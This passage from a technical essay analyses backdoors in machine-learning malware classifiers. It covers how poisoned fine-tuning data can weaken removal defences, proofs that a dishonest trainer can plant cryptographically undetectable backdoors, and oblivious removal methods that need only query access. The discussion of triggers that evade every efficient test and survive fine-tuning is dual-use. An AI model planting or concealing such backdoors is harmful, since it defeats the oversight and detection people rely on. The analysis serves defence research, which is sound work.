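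A linear classifier shows what such a file does during the repair. With cross-entropy loss, $\partial L/\partial f$ for a harmless file equals $p$, the probability of "malicious" that the classifier gives it. One training step therefore changes the weight of trigger feature $j$ by

$$\Delta w_j = -\eta\, p\, x_j$$

Each poisoned file makes the weight more negative, which strengthens the trigger. The effect is small when the classifier is already confident that the file is harmless, and 50 times larger at $p = 0.5$ than at $p = 0.01$. PBP's noise and FST's reset both make the network less certain about its trusted files. These steps help disturb a backdoor, but they could also make the network learn more from any poison in the fine-tuning set. An attacker who poisons unusual harmless files, as Tian and colleagues did, would raise $p$ further.

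Pruning can also work less well when some of the defender's trusted files carry the trigger. Suppose a backdoor unit outputs 10 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Its average output on clean files is 0, so Fine-Pruning removes it early. If 0.5% of the trusted files carry the trigger, the average is 0.05, and the defender may remove many other units first.

There is little experimental evidence on whether poisoned fine-tuning data weakens backdoor removal. A few poisoned reference images weakened the PSMA defence in TrojAI, but PSMA doesn't fine-tune the suspect network. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test PBP with a poisoned fine-tuning set.

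### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, not just the ones researchers try in experiments, but it needs assumptions. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, argues that all backdoor defences need assumptions, whether or not their designers state them.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The result has two versions, depending on what the tester can see.

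In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. This version applies to any training procedure and rests on a basic assumption of modern cryptography, that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient search will find even one input for which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers.

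In the white-box version, the tester has all the weights and the training data. The main proof covers networks built on Random Fourier Features, whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers, so that training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the source of the random numbers. If $h$ is an honestly trained network, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one and $A$ any efficient test that outputs 1 for "backdoored", then

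$$\big|\,P[A(\tilde h)=1] - P[A(h)=1]\,\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

where $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any power of the problem size $n$. Every efficient detector therefore has an AUC of practically 0.5 on such networks. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on the same assumption. A similar proof covers random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the kind that output zero for negative inputs, and assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data.

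Another theorem in the paper shows that every neural network has a counterpart of similar size that gives the same answers but has zero gradient for every loss function. Gradient descent never changes this counterpart, so fine-tuning leaves any backdoor in it intact. The theorem doesn't cover repairs that first add noise to all the weights or reset a layer, as PBP and FST do. A defender with access to the weights would notice that training had no effect. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can survive gradient descent.

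These theorems concern a vendor who controls training, while the usual malware attacker only adds files to a feed. Goldwasser and colleagues write that poisoning strategies would probably be detectable, and cite spectral methods that find poisoned data. Their judgement is based on experiments and may not hold for malware, where spectral signatures missed most of the poisoned files in tests by Severi and colleagues.

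Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker influences training only through the labels, the rule that decides which inputs count as triggered can't be cryptographically hard to recover. The training procedure learned this rule from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. Experiments on four language models agreed with the theorem. The theorem gives a malware defender little help, because clean-label attackers don't change the labels and a buyer has no samples known to carry the trigger. Kaneko also points out that recovering the rule is different from detecting or removing a backdoor.

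### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding out whether there is one. The defender uses the suspect model $\tilde f$ to build a new model $g$ in such a way that $g$ hardly depends on which $\tilde f$ the vendor supplied. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the probability distribution of $g$, given the random choices in the procedure, and $\mathcal{G}^{\mathrm{ideal}}$ a distribution of clean models fixed independently of $\tilde f$. The strongest form of the guarantee is

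$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{G},\, \mathcal{G}^{\mathrm{ideal}}) \le \mathrm{negl}(s)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and $s$ is a security setting that the defender chooses. This must hold for every $\tilde f$ that is accurate enough on ordinary inputs, however maliciously the vendor chose it.

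The simplest case to follow has features $x_i$ that are each $+1$ or $-1$. Any function of such features is a weighted sum of products of features, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. Suppose that the true label equals $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1 = -1$, which is a small decision tree. Then

$$h(x) = \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_3$$

Suppose the vendor's model disagrees with $h$ on 1% of all inputs, chosen in the most harmful way. Each disagreement changes the output by 2, so no coefficient can move by more than 0.02. The four real coefficients are still near 0.5 in size, and all the others are at most 0.02. The defender queries the model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds all the large coefficients, then discards the model and estimates those four coefficients from fresh labelled samples. The new model leaves out the small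 coefficients, so it doesn't contain the vendor's malicious changes.

The theorem covers functions whose nonzero coefficients all have size at least $\tau$, including shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few features. Goldwasser and colleagues also treat functions with real-valued outputs. For these, the defender calculates a safe answer for one input at a time instead of building a whole model. In the table, $n$ is the number of features and $\delta$ is the error the defender will accept in that answer.

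| True labels are close to | Defender needs | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A function with only large coefficients | Queries and labelled samples | A new model that is almost independent of the vendor's choices |
| A linear function | Queries only | An answer within $\delta$ of a fixed clean function, if the model's usual error is below $\delta/20n$ |
| A linear function plus benign random noise | Queries and labelled samples | Error growth from $\delta/n$ to only $\delta/n^{1/10}$, with no systematic bias |
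| A polynomial of degree $d$ | Queries only | An answer within $\delta$, if the usual error is below $\delta/O(nd^2)^d$ |

For a linear function, the defender draws two random points that lie on a straight line with the input in question, $x^*$. If the points are at distances $r$ and $r'$ from $x^*$ and the model's answers there are $a$ and $a'$, extending the line back to $x^*$ gives

$$y^* = \frac{r'a - ra'}{r'-r}$$

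The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median. Each point on its own is an ordinary random input, so the model is usually correct there even if $x^*$ carries the trigger. With many features, random points tend to lie at nearly the same distance from $x^*$. This makes the denominator small, which magnifies errors and explains the factor of $n$.

Randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers at points close to $x^*$, lacks this protection because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers at all the points around a chosen input.

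All these methods need only query access, so they would work on a product whose internals the defender cannot inspect. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled samples. The methods' security assumes only that the true labels, which the attacker does not control, follow a function from the class each method is designed for.

### How both theorems can be true

The 2022 black-box undetectability theorem shows that it is infeasible to tell whether a given model has a backdoor. The 2024 method works without this knowledge, because it processes clean and backdoored models the same way and produces almost the same result from both. Comparing a model before and after removal wouldn't reveal a backdoor either. On random inputs the two versions would show ordinary small differences, and the inputs that activate the backdoor are too rare to turn up by chance. The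 theorem applies to any training procedure, while removal works only when the true labels follow a simple enough rule.

The removal guarantee is that the model will be about as safe as one from a clean source, which can have weaknesses of its own and may still misclassify some triggered files. In malware experiments, this means attack success should fall to the clean-model baseline, which may still be 70% for the blended EMBER trigger. The guarantee is still much more informative about removal than PBP's convergence theorem, which doesn't involve the trigger.

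### Distance from a real malware classifier

The 2024 theorems assume that inputs are uniformly distributed. With 10,000 yes-or-no features, a typical input would then have about 5,000 of them, whereas a real Android app lacks nearly all of them. Such a random vector does not correspond to any working program, so it has no true label. The defender therefore could not check the vendor's model on these vectors or collect the labelled samples that the method needs.

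The accuracy requirements are also far beyond what malware classifiers achieve. For decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of features, Goldwasser and colleagues require an error rate on the order of $1/n^2$. With 10,000 features, that is about one mistake in 100 million files, while the clean Android network of Nguyen and colleagues would make about 1.5 million mistakes on the same number of files. The requirement is looser for much shallower trees, but a handful of yes-or-no questions is unlikely to separate malware from harmless software well. The linear method applied to EMBER's 2,351 features would need typical errors below $\delta/47{,}020$, and nothing suggests that a file's true label is a linear function of those features.

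The theorems do match the malware problem in one respect, since they allow the attacker to choose the input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, studies a related game in which the trigger is chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it would win too easily. That game differs from the malware problem, where malware authors choose their own triggers.

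Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they don't know of a general condition on the data that is both necessary and sufficient for removal. They propose looking for broader classes of data that allow removal, and for methods that also use the model's weights. A version of their method for malware classifiers would have to work with sparse, dependent features and query the model only on vectors that real programs can produce.
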